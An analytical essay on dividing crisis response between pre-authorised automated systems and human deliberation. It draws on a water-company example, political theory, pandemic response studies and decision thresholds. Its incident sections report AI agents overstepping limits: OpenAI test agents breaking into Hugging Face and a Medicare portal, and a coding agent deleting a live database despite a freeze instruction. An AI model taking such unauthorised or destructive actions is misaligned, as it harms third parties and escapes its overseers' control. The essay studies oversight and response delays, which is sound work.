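# Dividing crisis response between automated systems and human deliberation

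## Why deliberation takes time, and what separating execution from authority means

Dividing crisis response between automated systems and human deliberation means that machines carry out emergency measures people set and approved beforehand, while people keep the power to stop or undo those measures and remain accountable for them. This matters wherever harm can occur before people have time to meet and decide, as it can in computer networks, financial markets and public utilities.

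The problem is much older than computers. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) mentions an innocent man whose neighbor's house is on fire. Pulling down the man's house would stop the fire, but he has done nothing wrong, and the law protects his property. If an assembly paused to hear him and vote, the street would probably burn down.

When a crisis leaves no time to deliberate, one option is to let an official act at once and justify it later. A newer option is to let a machine act on instructions that an assembly gave months earlier.

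### The parts of an arrangement

Suppose a city's water company has sensors on its mains and motor-driven valves that can cut off a district. In March, after a public hearing, the city council votes to let the valves close automatically when the sensors detect contamination.

| Term | Meaning | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative institution | A body, such as a parliament, court, board or citizens' assembly, that decides after an exchange of reasons under a fixed procedure | The city council |
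| Legitimacy | The standing of a decision as one that those bound by it have reason to accept, because of who made it, how they made it and what it achieves | The reasons a household has to put up with a dry tap |
| Execution layer | The automated part, which detects conditions and acts on them without asking a person each time | Sensors, control software, valves |
| Legitimacy layer | The people and procedures that authorise, limit, stop, review and answer for what the execution layer does | The council, the duty engineer, the auditor and the rules they work under |
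| Pre-authorisation | A human decision, taken before a crisis, that permits a defined action when defined conditions hold | The March vote |
| Trigger | The measurable condition that starts a pre-authorised response | Two sensors above the limit for one minute |
| Action envelope | The set of actions an automated system may take alone, with their limits on scope, size, rate and duration | Closing the valves of one district for at most four hours |
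| Intervention point | A defined moment at which a person or body can approve, veto, pause, override or reverse an automated action | The alert to the duty engineer, who can then reopen the valves |
| Veto window | The time between the announcement of an automated action and its taking effect, during which people can stop it | None for the closure; thirty minutes before the system flushes the pipes |
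| Human in the loop | Nothing happens until a person approves | The valves wait for the engineer |
| Human on the loop | The system acts while a person supervises and can stop it | The valves close and the engineer watches |
| Circuit breaker | An automatic halt that takes effect when a measure crosses a set limit, and that people can afterwards reset | Automatic closures stop if pressure at the hospital drops too low |
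| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a power or measure on a set date unless someone renews it | The permission lapses after two years without a new vote |

Authority and execution are usually close together, because the official who decides to close a valve also gives the order. The arrangement above separates them. The software can close the valve, but its only authority to do so comes from the March vote. If the vote did not cover the case, the closure is unauthorized, even if the machinery worked correctly.

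### What the delay buys

A council that decides properly goes through several steps, and each takes time for a reason. First it gives notice, so that the people a decision will affect learn of it while they can still influence it. Some of them know things the council does not, such as that a dialysis clinic in the district has no water tank. Then the council hears evidence to test the factual claim behind the proposal. A crew cleaning pipes upstream might have set off a contamination alarm, for example, and somebody has to call the crew to find out.

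When people can object to a proposal, its proposer has to give reasons to those who stand to lose from it. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) describes a tradition of thought that expects this requirement to weed out arguments serving only a private interest. Whether it does depends on the forum. Scharpf doubts that party politics meets the expectation, because election campaigns are poor settings for seeking the truth and parties also want to win office.

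The vote ends the debate at a known time and records who agreed. In a later review, a court, an auditor or the council itself compares what happened with what the proposer promised, and changes the rule or removes the person responsible.

Evidence and objection mainly correct errors. Consent comes mostly from notice and the vote, and the record of the vote, together with review, makes it possible to hold someone to account. Changing when these steps happen weakens some of their functions more than others. An advance vote can supply consent for a whole class of events, and review can wait until the danger has passed, but evidence about tonight's alarm is available only tonight. Pre-authorisation saves time largely by giving up error correction in the particular case and relying instead on a measurement that somebody chose months ago. It also makes objection less effective, because in March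 the clinic may not have known that it would be the one without water.

### Who decides, how they decide, and what results

Whether people will accept an automated measure depends on its legitimacy as well as its effectiveness. Scharpf argues that people who regard a government as legitimate feel obliged to comply even when a policy hurts them and they could easily evade it. Without that belief, a government would be either ineffective or a police state. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the interests at stake, so policies that cut deeply into life, liberty or property need a stronger justification than policies that leave everyone slightly better off. By that standard, a system that cuts off water needs a much stronger justification than a filter that discards junk network traffic.

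He distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* rests on trust that government responds to the preferences of the governed, and elections are its main instrument. *Output legitimacy* rests on trust that policies effectively solve common problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns whether the process between the two is efficient, transparent and open to the people it affects, and whether someone is responsible for the result.

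Both scholars write about the European Union, and the extension to machines is not theirs, but it is useful. The water company's valves may protect the city well, which counts as output. The council's vote supplies input. Throughput would come from published rules, a log of every closure and a named person who has to explain it. Scharpf holds that strength on one dimension cannot fully make up for weakness on another. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) makes the same point about throughput, which is indispensable but cannot replace input or output. Showing that an automated measure works therefore answers only part of the question, as does keeping an excellent audit log for a measure that nobody with the right to approve it ever approved.

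The speed problem also arises in constitutional design, because output legitimacy requires both safeguards against abuse and the capacity to act. According to Scharpf, more safeguards generally create more veto players, which reduces a government's capacity for effective action. He places the United Kingdom near one extreme, with few obstacles to action, and Germany near the other, where reform has proved very difficult.

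Democracies already ease this tension in one way, by delegating. Independent central banks and regulatory agencies make real policy choices without a vote on each. In Scharpf's account, this is tolerable because legislation generally sets their purposes and the means they may use, and because an ordinary law could reverse their choices or end their independence. (The European Central Bank is more insulated because its mandate rests on a treaty.) An execution layer could be set up the same way, with a stated purpose, listed means, and a legislature able to take the power back. The analogy fails in one respect. Valve software cannot appear before a committee and give reasons, as a central bank governor can, so a person has to do it on the system's behalf.

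### The older answer: give the power to a person

For most of political history, the remedy for slow assemblies was to let one person act quickly. Locke called this power *prerogative*, the discretion to act for the public good without the direction of the law, and sometimes against it. He gave two reasons for allowing it. First, the lawmaking body is not always in session, and it is usually "too numerous, and so too slow" for the speed that execution requires. Second, nobody can foresee every accident, and laws applied with "inflexible rigour" to every person on every occasion will do harm.

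Automation addresses the first reason but not the second. It may make matters worse, because a pre-authorised rule that a machine carries out exactly as written has almost no flexibility.

Locke warned that when good rulers use prerogative well, the people let it grow, and a worse successor then claims the enlarged power as a right. He also asked who shall judge whether a ruler has used it properly. He answered that there is no judge on earth between an executive with this power and a legislature that meets only when the executive calls it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he means resist. Resistance is a poor review procedure, and much of later constitutional design consists of attempts to find a better one.

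In the Roman Republic, the people who declared an emergency were not normally the ones who exercised emergency power. A consul, usually at the Senate's prompting, named a dictator, who held command for a stated task and for no more than six months. The office served the Republic in this form for centuries. Sulla revived it in 82 BC without the time limit, and Caesar was dictator for life when he died.

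The best-known modern defence of letting one person decide quickly is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it is quicker, can keep secrets and knows more about the threat. Critics object that frightened governments overreact, but Posner and Vermeule reply that judges and legislators feel the same fear, and that fear can also help people concentrate. They also dispute the claim that emergency powers only ever expand, because no one has shown a general mechanism that would cause this. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they go further and argue that politics and public opinion restrain a modern president far more than statutes do.

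The need for speed is a strong argument for deferring to the executive in the first hours of a crisis. It is a much weaker argument for deferring during later review, because a court that sits six months later has time to deliberate. By then, the case for deference has to rest on the executive's superior knowledge. Someone can therefore accept that the executive should act first and still believe that its actions should be reviewed afterwards.

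In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman explains why power tends to shift to executives even outside emergencies. He points out that the classical separation of powers expected legislatures to deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts to judge past acts, and executives to deal with the present. As technology, economic life and social change speed up, rules go out of date sooner, more matters seem to demand an immediate response, and legislatures hand broad discretion to the executive because it can act quickly. Scheuerman regards this as a threat to liberal democracy, while Posner and Vermeule describe largely the same shift with much less alarm.

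However, the argument about acceleration applies to the executive too. If power shifts to whoever reacts fastest, a minister who needs twenty minutes to read a briefing is too slow for some events.

### The newer answer: give a pre-authorised action to a machine

Network security has relied on automated defences for some time. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers send traffic to one server until it can no longer serve its real users. Automated defences filter or divert the traffic without waiting for an engineer to approve each step.

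*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) argues for extending this pattern to crisis response in general. The white paper appeared in May 2025 under the name of the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, and its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. Its subject is *agentic AI*, meaning systems that perceive, reason and act with little human involvement. The chapter on crises opens by criticizing present arrangements, in which command structures are separate, staff update dashboards by hand, and procedures wait for a human decision while attackers use AI to work faster.

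Ilves and colleagues propose instead that AI systems look for early signals and constantly simulate possible crises. When a real one starts, AI takes the first steps before people in the loop have time to react. Those steps include raising alert levels, sending out repair teams, answering requests for help and handling the first communication with the public. People move from making decisions to supervising them, or from in the loop to on the loop. Ilves and colleagues admit this may feel uncomfortable. They expect those who let machines go first to gain an edge and have more attention left for hard thinking, but they offer no evidence for that.

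The step from network defence to alert levels is larger than the white paper suggests. Dropping a packet of data has a limited effect, and an operator can quickly stop doing it. A mistake locks out some genuine users for a while. A raised alert level is public, and other people respond in ways that cancelling the alert does not undo: hospitals clear beds, markets move, and a neighbouring state may raise its own alert level.

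Ilves and colleagues see part of this difficulty and end the chapter with open questions. They ask how a system would detect spoofed or poisoned data, what it should do when networks fail, and whether agents could work safely in degraded or contested conditions and fall back gracefully when they cannot. They also ask whether governments need a shared doctrine, or even treaties, for emergencies in which the agents of several states and companies act at once. Elsewhere in the chapter they warn that uncoordinated agents could work at cross-purposes. Their last question is what governance would keep automated protection from becoming a provocation. An automated defence could misread the intent behind an ambiguous signal and launch countermeasures, which the other side could take for an attack. They do not propose any such governance in that chapter, and they say early on that the paper does not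 cover AI safety or AI regulation in depth.

Their chapter on policymaking does list some safeguards. Every agent decision should be traceable to its reasoning steps, every agent should have a legal link to a responsible person or institution, services should publish their error rates, and people should be able to contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running. But the first response is over before anyone can react, and an override protects people only if the action lasts long enough for someone to stop it or its effects are reversible.

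A second version followed in October 2025. According to a trade-press article, ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* (2025), it has first-response agents mobilise resources within seconds of detecting a threat, and it adds audit trails and clear paths for escalating matters to human overseers. These additions partly provide a legitimacy layer. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) calls the vision "highly speculative", referring mainly to its proposal that agents continually rewrite regulations to meet goals set by lawmakers. Practice was still well behind in June 2026, when the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB, 2026) described the most visible government uses of AI as chatbots and drafting tools, with humans still making the decisions and starting every action.

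Supervising an agent that acts all day also requires people who can watch it all day and have the technical knowledge to understand what they see. Many public bodies do not have such people. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Project teams there asked for approval when they started something new or added a feature, and once approval came, the agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. A white paper that moves staff "on the loop" does not give an office set up to approve projects the capacity to monitor an agent continuously. The paper acknowledges that six interviews in one country cannot show how common this problem is.

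The water company's valves also differ from the agents in the white paper because they follow a rule that any citizen can read, so the council has authorized the act itself. An agent that uses its own reasoning to choose a measure the council never listed is exercising discretion. It might handle the unforeseen case better than a fixed rule would, which is relevant to Locke's second reason. But then it holds something very like prerogative, and nobody can vote it out or punish it.

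### One contaminated main, two answers

At three o'clock on a Sunday morning, two sensors show contamination entering a main in which the water moves at one metre per second.

Under the older approach, the control room phones the duty engineer, who has the legal power to close any valve she thinks necessary. She reads the data, calls around to check whether a crew is cleaning pipes, and gives the order thirty minutes after the alarm. By then the contamination has travelled 1,800 metres. The engineer makes the decision herself, using the facts available that night, and is accountable for it afterwards.

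Under the newer approach, the valves close once the readings have stayed above the limit for one minute. The contamination travels 60 metres in that time, not counting the time the valves take to move. The council made this decision in March, and nobody made one that night. Its members are responsible for the rule, including the rate of false alarms they accepted. The company is responsible for the sensors and the software, and the engineer only for what she did after the alert reached her.

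If the contamination is real, closing the valves automatically has protected most of a district. But suppose it was a false alarm and a house in the district was on fire. The engineer, phoning around, might well have heard about the fire and left the hydrants running. The software closes the valves as the council said it should, and the fire crew loses its water. Under a rule that ties every automated system to a responsible person, that person would probably be the engineer, although she had no chance to act within that minute. The councillors who approved the closure in March without asking about hydrants made the mistake, and they are the people to question.

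## Finding where the time goes in a crisis response

The water company's duty engineer gave the order to close the valves thirty minutes after the alarm. Suppose she needed four minutes to wake up and log in, twenty-five to read the data and phone around, and one to decide and give the order. If the council had automated only the decision and the order, the contamination would have travelled 1,740 metres instead of 1,800. The automatic rule did far better because it also removed the phone calls.

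Automating the decision in a crisis response speeds up the response only if the decision caused the delay. People who find a response too slow tend to blame the decision and propose automating it. Designers therefore need to measure each part of the delay before choosing which to automate.

### Four stages of delay

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | At the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm begins | A signal reaches a person or system able to respond | The sensors raise the alarm |
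| Verification | The signal arrives | Responders have enough evidence to treat it as real | The engineer rules out a cleaning crew |
| Authorisation | The evidence is in hand | Someone with the power to do so permits a specific action | The engineer gives the order |
| Execution | Permission is in hand | The action takes effect | The valves finish closing |

If the four stages follow one another, the total delay is the sum of their durations. To measure them, an organisation needs five times from each incident: when the harm began, when the first signal arrived, when somebody confirmed it, when somebody gave permission to act, and when the action took effect. Logs, call records and minutes usually supply the last four, but investigators often have to reconstruct when the harm began. An organisation that counts from its first alarm leaves out the detection stage and will underestimate the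 total delay.

Removing a stage sometimes saves less time than the stage's measured length, because stages can overlap or reopen. If a crew has to drive to a hand-operated valve and sets off while the engineer is still phoning, a quicker decision saves time only if the crew would otherwise have had to wait at the valve for the order. New evidence can also reopen verification after an order has gone out.

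Authorisation time includes both deliberation and the wait for it to begin. A board that meets only on Thursdays may take a week to decide, even if it debates for only an hour. An emergency phone rota would remove most of the wait and keep the debate, while automating the decision would remove both.

### What a day of delay costs

The value of saving time depends on how the harm grows. If harm doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a delay of *T* days. For example, an outbreak that doubles every 3 days will double four times, growing 16-fold, before a 12-day response takes effect.

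Suppose authorisation accounted for 2 of the 12 days. Without it, the delay is 10 days and the growth is 2^(10/3), or about 10-fold. The harm at the moment of action is then about 37% smaller, which is a worthwhile reduction, but most of the growth would still happen. The table shows one way the 12 days might be split between stages, and what removing each stage alone would achieve.

| Stage | Days | Growth if this stage took no time |
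|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 4-fold |
| Verification | 3 | 8-fold |
| Authorisation | 2 | About 10-fold |
| Execution | 1 | About 13-fold |

In this example, saving a day at any stage cuts the harm at the moment of action by about 21%. Detection is the best stage to shorten because it takes the longest. Halving detection time would limit the growth in harm to 8-fold, a better result than removing the authorisation stage entirely.

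How much the same two-day delay matters depends on how quickly harm doubles. If harm doubles every 30 days, removing the delay reduces harm by less than 5%. If it doubles every three hours, harm doubles sixteen times in two days, growing more than 65,000-fold, so any authorisation has to come before the event.

The formula assumes that growth continues at a steady rate and that the response stops it immediately. Some harms follow other patterns. Contamination in the water main spreads the same distance every minute, so each minute saved protects the same length of pipe. A threshold can also matter more than the rate. If the contamination reaches a hospital after twenty minutes, cutting the response from thirty minutes to twenty-five doesn't protect the hospital, but cutting it to nineteen does.

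### Deliberation and speed in the pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether deliberation slows a response. In early 2020 nearly every government faced the same virus and a similar list of possible restrictions, and a team at Oxford recorded daily which ones each government adopted. Political scientists and economists then compared democracies with other regimes, reasoning that agreement should take longer when more people can object. The argument resembles Locke's complaint about numerous assemblies, though democracy is only a stand-in for deliberation.

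Several studies did find that democracies responded more slowly to COVID-19. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found this among the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* (Piazza and Stronko, 2020) found it in a worldwide sample. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) followed governments for nearly two years and found that democratic ones acted more slowly and took milder measures.

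By contrast, Wehner and Hallerberg (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, reported that democracies locked down faster and that leaders' personal traits made little difference. Cronert, in *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*, found that democracies tended to close schools sooner, and *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics* attributes their speed to electoral competition. Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional and Institutional Structural Determinants of Policy Responsiveness to Protect Citizens*, offered a mathematical model of why democracies might respond faster. According to *Democracy against COVID-19*, an article about the research, the team's data also suggested that democracies responded faster.

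Some results fit neither pattern. *Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2020) found that the answer changed within weeks. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, lists a study by Chen and colleagues in which democracy did not predict speed.

| Study | Countries | What the researchers measured | Were democracies slower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36, all in the OECD | Time from the first confirmed case to each of five nationwide measures | Yes |
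| Piazza and Stronko | About 90 for timing, 121 for strictness | Time from the 100th reported case to the strictest measures | Yes, by five to six days |
| Redlin | 173 | Daily restrictions, January 2020 to October 2021 | Yes |
| Wehner and Hallerberg | 188 | Timing of lockdowns | No, faster |
| Cronert | 134 | Time from the 10th confirmed case to school closure | No, faster |
| *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics* | 170 | Timing of school closures and other measures in early 2020 | No, faster |
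| Shvetsova's team, in *Democracy against COVID-19* | 64 | Strictness of measures by governments at different levels, January to May 2020 | No, faster |
| Chiplunkar and Das | 125 | Daily strictness, from four weeks before the first case to seven weeks after | At first, but they caught up |
| Chen and colleagues, in *COVID-19 and democracy* | 152 | Rate of change in strictness | No clear difference |

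### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count preparation before the first case or action after it. Chiplunkar and Das found that non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case. Within a week after it, democracies had matched them on closures and limits on movement, and had overtaken them on testing, contact tracing and public information.

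Measuring response time from reported cases has another weakness, because the count depends on how much a country tests. A government that tests few people reaches its 100th reported case late, which makes its restrictions look early. Piazza and Stronko list South Sudan as adopting its strictest measures 12 days before its 100th case, and Nigeria 13 days before. Some of this lead may reflect foresight, as they suggest for poorer countries that expected their hospitals to fail, and some may reflect a lack of testing.

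Causation can also run backwards, because an early lockdown slows the spread and postpones the 100th case, which makes the lockdown look earlier still. Wehner and Hallerberg designed their study to deal with this problem and with selection bias, which arises when the countries in a sample differ systematically from those left out. Their study covers 188 countries, more than any other in the table. These are good reasons to give its results more weight than those of the quick studies of 2020, although it concerns only lockdowns.

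The measured delay also depends on when the clock stops. Piazza and Stronko stop it when a government reaches its strictest level, so a government that acts early and tightens later counts as slow. Their introduction repeats press accounts that credited South Korea and Singapore with early preparation and faulted the United States and Iran. Yet by their measure, South Korea took 30 days and Singapore 26, while the United States took 16 and Iran 15. The measure therefore doesn't show how soon a government began to respond. They find that democracies were slower on average, but the most extreme cases show the opposite. Democratic Taiwan reached its strictest level 25 days before its 100th case, and China reached its own 67 days after.

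Sebhatu and colleagues restricted their sample to the OECD, so they compared countries with similar economies and health systems, but also mostly compared strong democracies with slightly weaker ones. They found a *hazard ratio* of 0.939 for each point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy. This ratio compares the rates at which countries adopt a measure on any given day. Over nine points, a typical gap between countries in this sample, it compounds to about 0.57, meaning the more democratic country adopts at a rate roughly 43% lower. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.881 to 0.999 per point, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result came mainly from school and workplace closures. They found no comparable slowdown in cancelling public events or restricting movement.

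Copying had a clearer effect. Each time a country adopted a measure, the adoption rate among others in its region rose by 32%, and about four-fifths of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks. More democratic governments were especially responsive to their neighbours. These governments seem to have shortened the verification stage by treating a neighbour's decision as evidence. That saves time, but a closure in one country is weak evidence of how many hospital beds are available in another.

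### More people watching, more people deciding

Shvetsova and colleagues attribute the possible advantage of democracies to redundancy, meaning that several parts of a system can do the same job. They point to early 2020, when the American and British leaders both dismissed the threat at first. British policy largely followed the leader's position, while American states and public agencies acted on their own.

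In the model, each government has a probability ε of missing a real threat. If *m* governments watch independently and each can protect the same citizen, that citizen goes unprotected only if all of them miss the threat. The probability of protection is therefore 1 − ε^*m*. A government that misses the threat can try again in the next period.

Three poor detectors can be much faster than one. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of missing the threat on any given day. A single government responds on the fifth day on average. With three governments, the chance that all of them miss it on a given day falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, and the first response comes on about the second day on average.

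The model leaves out deliberation by design. Its governments act automatically as soon as they receive a warning, so authorisation takes no time and the gain comes entirely from detection. By contrast, Sebhatu and colleagues expected democracies to be slower because of debate, opposition parties and courts, which mainly affect authorisation. A country could easily save time in one stage and lose it in the other. The studies in the table record when governments acted but do not time the earlier stages separately, so they cannot show how long authorisation took.

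The model covers only real threats, so it leaves out the false alarms that redundancy adds. If three governments each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless event for a threat, the chance that at least one of them acts needlessly is 27%. The benefit of redundancy also depends on the detectors being independent. Ten agencies that read the same faulty report can all miss the same outbreak, and governments that copy their neighbours are no longer independent.

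### When a late response is not a slow one

Sometimes a government responds late because it has decided to wait. *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics* argues that a state with strong administrative capacity can more easily hold back at first and contain an outbreak later. Consistent with this, Cronert found that countries with more effective governments took longer to close schools, and Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries with more hospital beds were slower to adopt restrictions. The evidence on wealth is more mixed. Piazza and Stronko found that richer countries were slower to respond, while Redlin found that they were quicker.

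Someone measuring how long a government takes to close schools cannot tell whether the cabinet is still debating or has decided to keep them open for now. An organisation measuring its own delays has the same problem, so it should record each decision to wait and when it was made. Otherwise, its authorisation stage will look much longer than it was.

A fast response is also not necessarily a good one. Sebhatu and colleagues do not claim to know the best time for any country to act. They warn that restrictions imposed too early do serious social and economic harm and may wear out the public's willingness to comply. Chiplunkar and Das make no claim about deaths or infections, partly because non-democracies may find it easier to manipulate those figures. Shvetsova's team compared what governments did and did not compare their citizens' health afterwards.

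The pandemic studies do not justify assuming that deliberation is the slow stage. They also concern responses that took days or weeks, so they are weak evidence about crises that unfold in seconds.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) reconstructed the dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The date the tests resumed comes from CyberScoop.

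| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage on an OpenAI server. OpenAI revokes the compromised credentials and repairs the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and begins revoking credentials |
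| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, learns that it has already done so, and realises that its own agents were the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Published accounts leave unclear whether Hugging Face spent more time detecting the attack or responding to it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that moved through its systems over a weekend, and says the company detected it "earlier this week". The notice appeared on a Thursday, which suggests detection on Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack was over by 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it on Saturday the 11th, and most of the delay came in responding. If it detected the attack on Monday,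 the weekend passed before detection and the attack lasted longer. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later revised its account of how long the attack lasted.

As part of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals had waited too long for a person that weekend. The company already had the power it needed to act, but somebody had to see the alarm first.

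Verification also ran into a problem unrelated to deliberation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack commands in the log. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers and, by its own estimate, finished in hours a job that usually takes days. It now advises other companies to test and prepare such a model before an incident, which can save time in a crisis without taking any decision away from people.

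Hugging Face also acted on incomplete information, revoking credentials and rebuilding the affected machines without knowing who the attacker was. It expanded its account of the incident on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July. Responders need only enough evidence to justify the next action, and closing a breach requires less evidence than identifying the attacker.

At OpenAI, the long delay came before anyone had a decision to make about Hugging Face. Nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were behind it. The company identified the attack on its own systems on 19 July and began revoking credentials that day. It made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, partly by chance, through a request about credentials. Faster authorisation after OpenAI identified the attack could have saved hours at most.

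OpenAI had an earlier opportunity. By 4 July it had noticed the agents' activity and dealt with the immediate damage, and three days later it let the evaluations resume. The dates alone do not show whether it misunderstood the cause or understood it and accepted the risk. If it misunderstood the cause, verification failed; if it accepted the risk, authorisation failed by being too permissive rather than too slow.

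In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) states that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If this self-assessment is correct, the company had a means of faster detection but was not using it effectively where the agents were running. It plans better monitoring and alerting and a more centralised incident response process.

Independent evidence covers only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events from 7 to 13 July. The week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents came after that period, so the explanation for that delay comes mainly from OpenAI.

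### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Detection took more than half of the total delay, since at least 44 days had passed even if OpenAI learned of the access on August 1. The remaining 10 to 40 days, depending on the date in August, went to establishing what had happened and deciding to tell the government. Investigators may need better records to speed up the first task, while the company's leadership may need a deadline for the second. A rule requiring automatic notice as soon as OpenAI knew of the access could have saved at most 40 days, and only better monitoring could have saved the other 44 or more.

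## Choosing what may run automatically, and within what limits

If an organisation finds that the delay in its response comes from waiting for permission, it still has to decide which actions could safely go ahead without it. The water company's software could close valves, flush pipes or shut down the whole network, and the case for automating each is different.

### Five tests for a candidate action

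The first consideration is whether a person has time to decide. If contamination will reach the hospital in twenty minutes and the engineer needs thirty to decide, her approval would come too late to protect the hospital. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, expresses this as the ratio of the time available to the time a competent person needs, here 20/30, or about 0.67. When the ratio is below one, the organisation can either let the machine act within limits or give up the action. But the ratio can change. If the cleaning crews logged their work where the engineer could see it, she might need only ten minutes. The ratio would then be 2, and she could make the decision herself.

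Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". The test has to cover an action's consequences as well as the command itself. The engineer can reopen a valve in minutes, but that doesn't help a patient who has already missed dialysis. Ghanem also describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze changes. The data survived only because the platform had kept a snapshot.

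An action is also easier to automate if someone can write down the whole rule for taking it. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, tested this on 300 synthetic company projects, each of which had to pass reviews such as security and procurement. Given the written rules and the facts in structured form, an ordinary program got all 1,700 reviews right. Three AI language models got 95%, 83% and 74% of their reviews right, and got every review right in only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects. The program's perfect score is unsurprising because Canale supplied exactly the rules and facts it needed, but the comparison suggests that an action with a complete rule doesn't need an AI agent.

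People can agree on every fact about a closure and still disagree about whether to cut off a clinic to protect a school. A vote held in advance can settle that disagreement for a whole class of cases, but only if the voters know they are settling it. Otherwise, a software supplier may settle it for them by choosing a default setting.

Finally, someone might trigger the action on purpose. If the valves close whenever two sensors show contamination, an attacker who tampers with two sensors can cut off a district's supply without touching a valve.

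The table applies the tests to two of the company's actions.

| Test | Closing a district's valves for up to four hours | Flushing the pipes into the river |
|---|---|---|
| Is there time for a person to decide? | No, if the hospital is twenty minutes away | Yes, because the closed valves hold the contamination in place |
| Can someone undo it? | Mostly, by reopening the valves | No |
| Can the council write down the whole rule? | Nearly, as sensor readings and a time limit | Only partly, because the right choice depends on the contaminant |
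| Do people disagree about the values at stake? | Somewhat, over who goes without water | Strongly, if a town downstream drinks from the river |
| Can an attacker provoke it? | Yes, but the effect is temporary | Yes, and the damage could last |

These differences explain why the company closes the valves without a veto window but allows thirty minutes to veto flushing the pipes. Flushing may need a stronger safeguard, such as requiring the engineer's approval.

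### When to act on an alarm that may be false

The tests do not establish how sure the system must be before it acts, but a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *L* the harm avoided by acting now rather than after review, and *C* the harm caused by acting wrongly.

If the system acts at once, it makes a mistake when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits for review, the delay does harm when the alarm is true, so the expected cost is *pL*. Acting at once is better when

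*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

*Therapeutic Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1975) applies a version of the same rule in medicine to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain.

Suppose a wrongful closure costs 1 unit and a timely one avoids 9 units of harm. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the valves should close even when the alarm is probably false. If a wrongful closure costs 9 units instead, the threshold rises to 9/(9 + 9), or 50%. An alarm with a 20% chance of being true shows the difference:

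| | Expected cost of acting at once | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1, *L* = 9 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | Act |
| *C* = 9, *L* = 9 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | Wait |

Both *C* and *L* depend partly on how the organisation designs its response. *L* includes only the harm done while people review the alarm, so a faster review reduces it. If better records cut *L* from 9 to 1 while *C* stayed at 1, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%, and far fewer alarms would justify an automatic closure. *C* falls when people can undo a mistake sooner.

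The formula also shows when disagreement about values matters. Suppose residents put the cost of a wrongful closure anywhere between 1 and 9, and agree that *L* is 9. Their thresholds then run from 10% to 50%. If an alarm has a 70% chance of being true, they would all close the valves, and at 5% none of them would. Between 10% and 50%, the right action depends on whose estimate the company uses. The council should choose that estimate itself rather than leave the choice to whoever sets the sensor limits.

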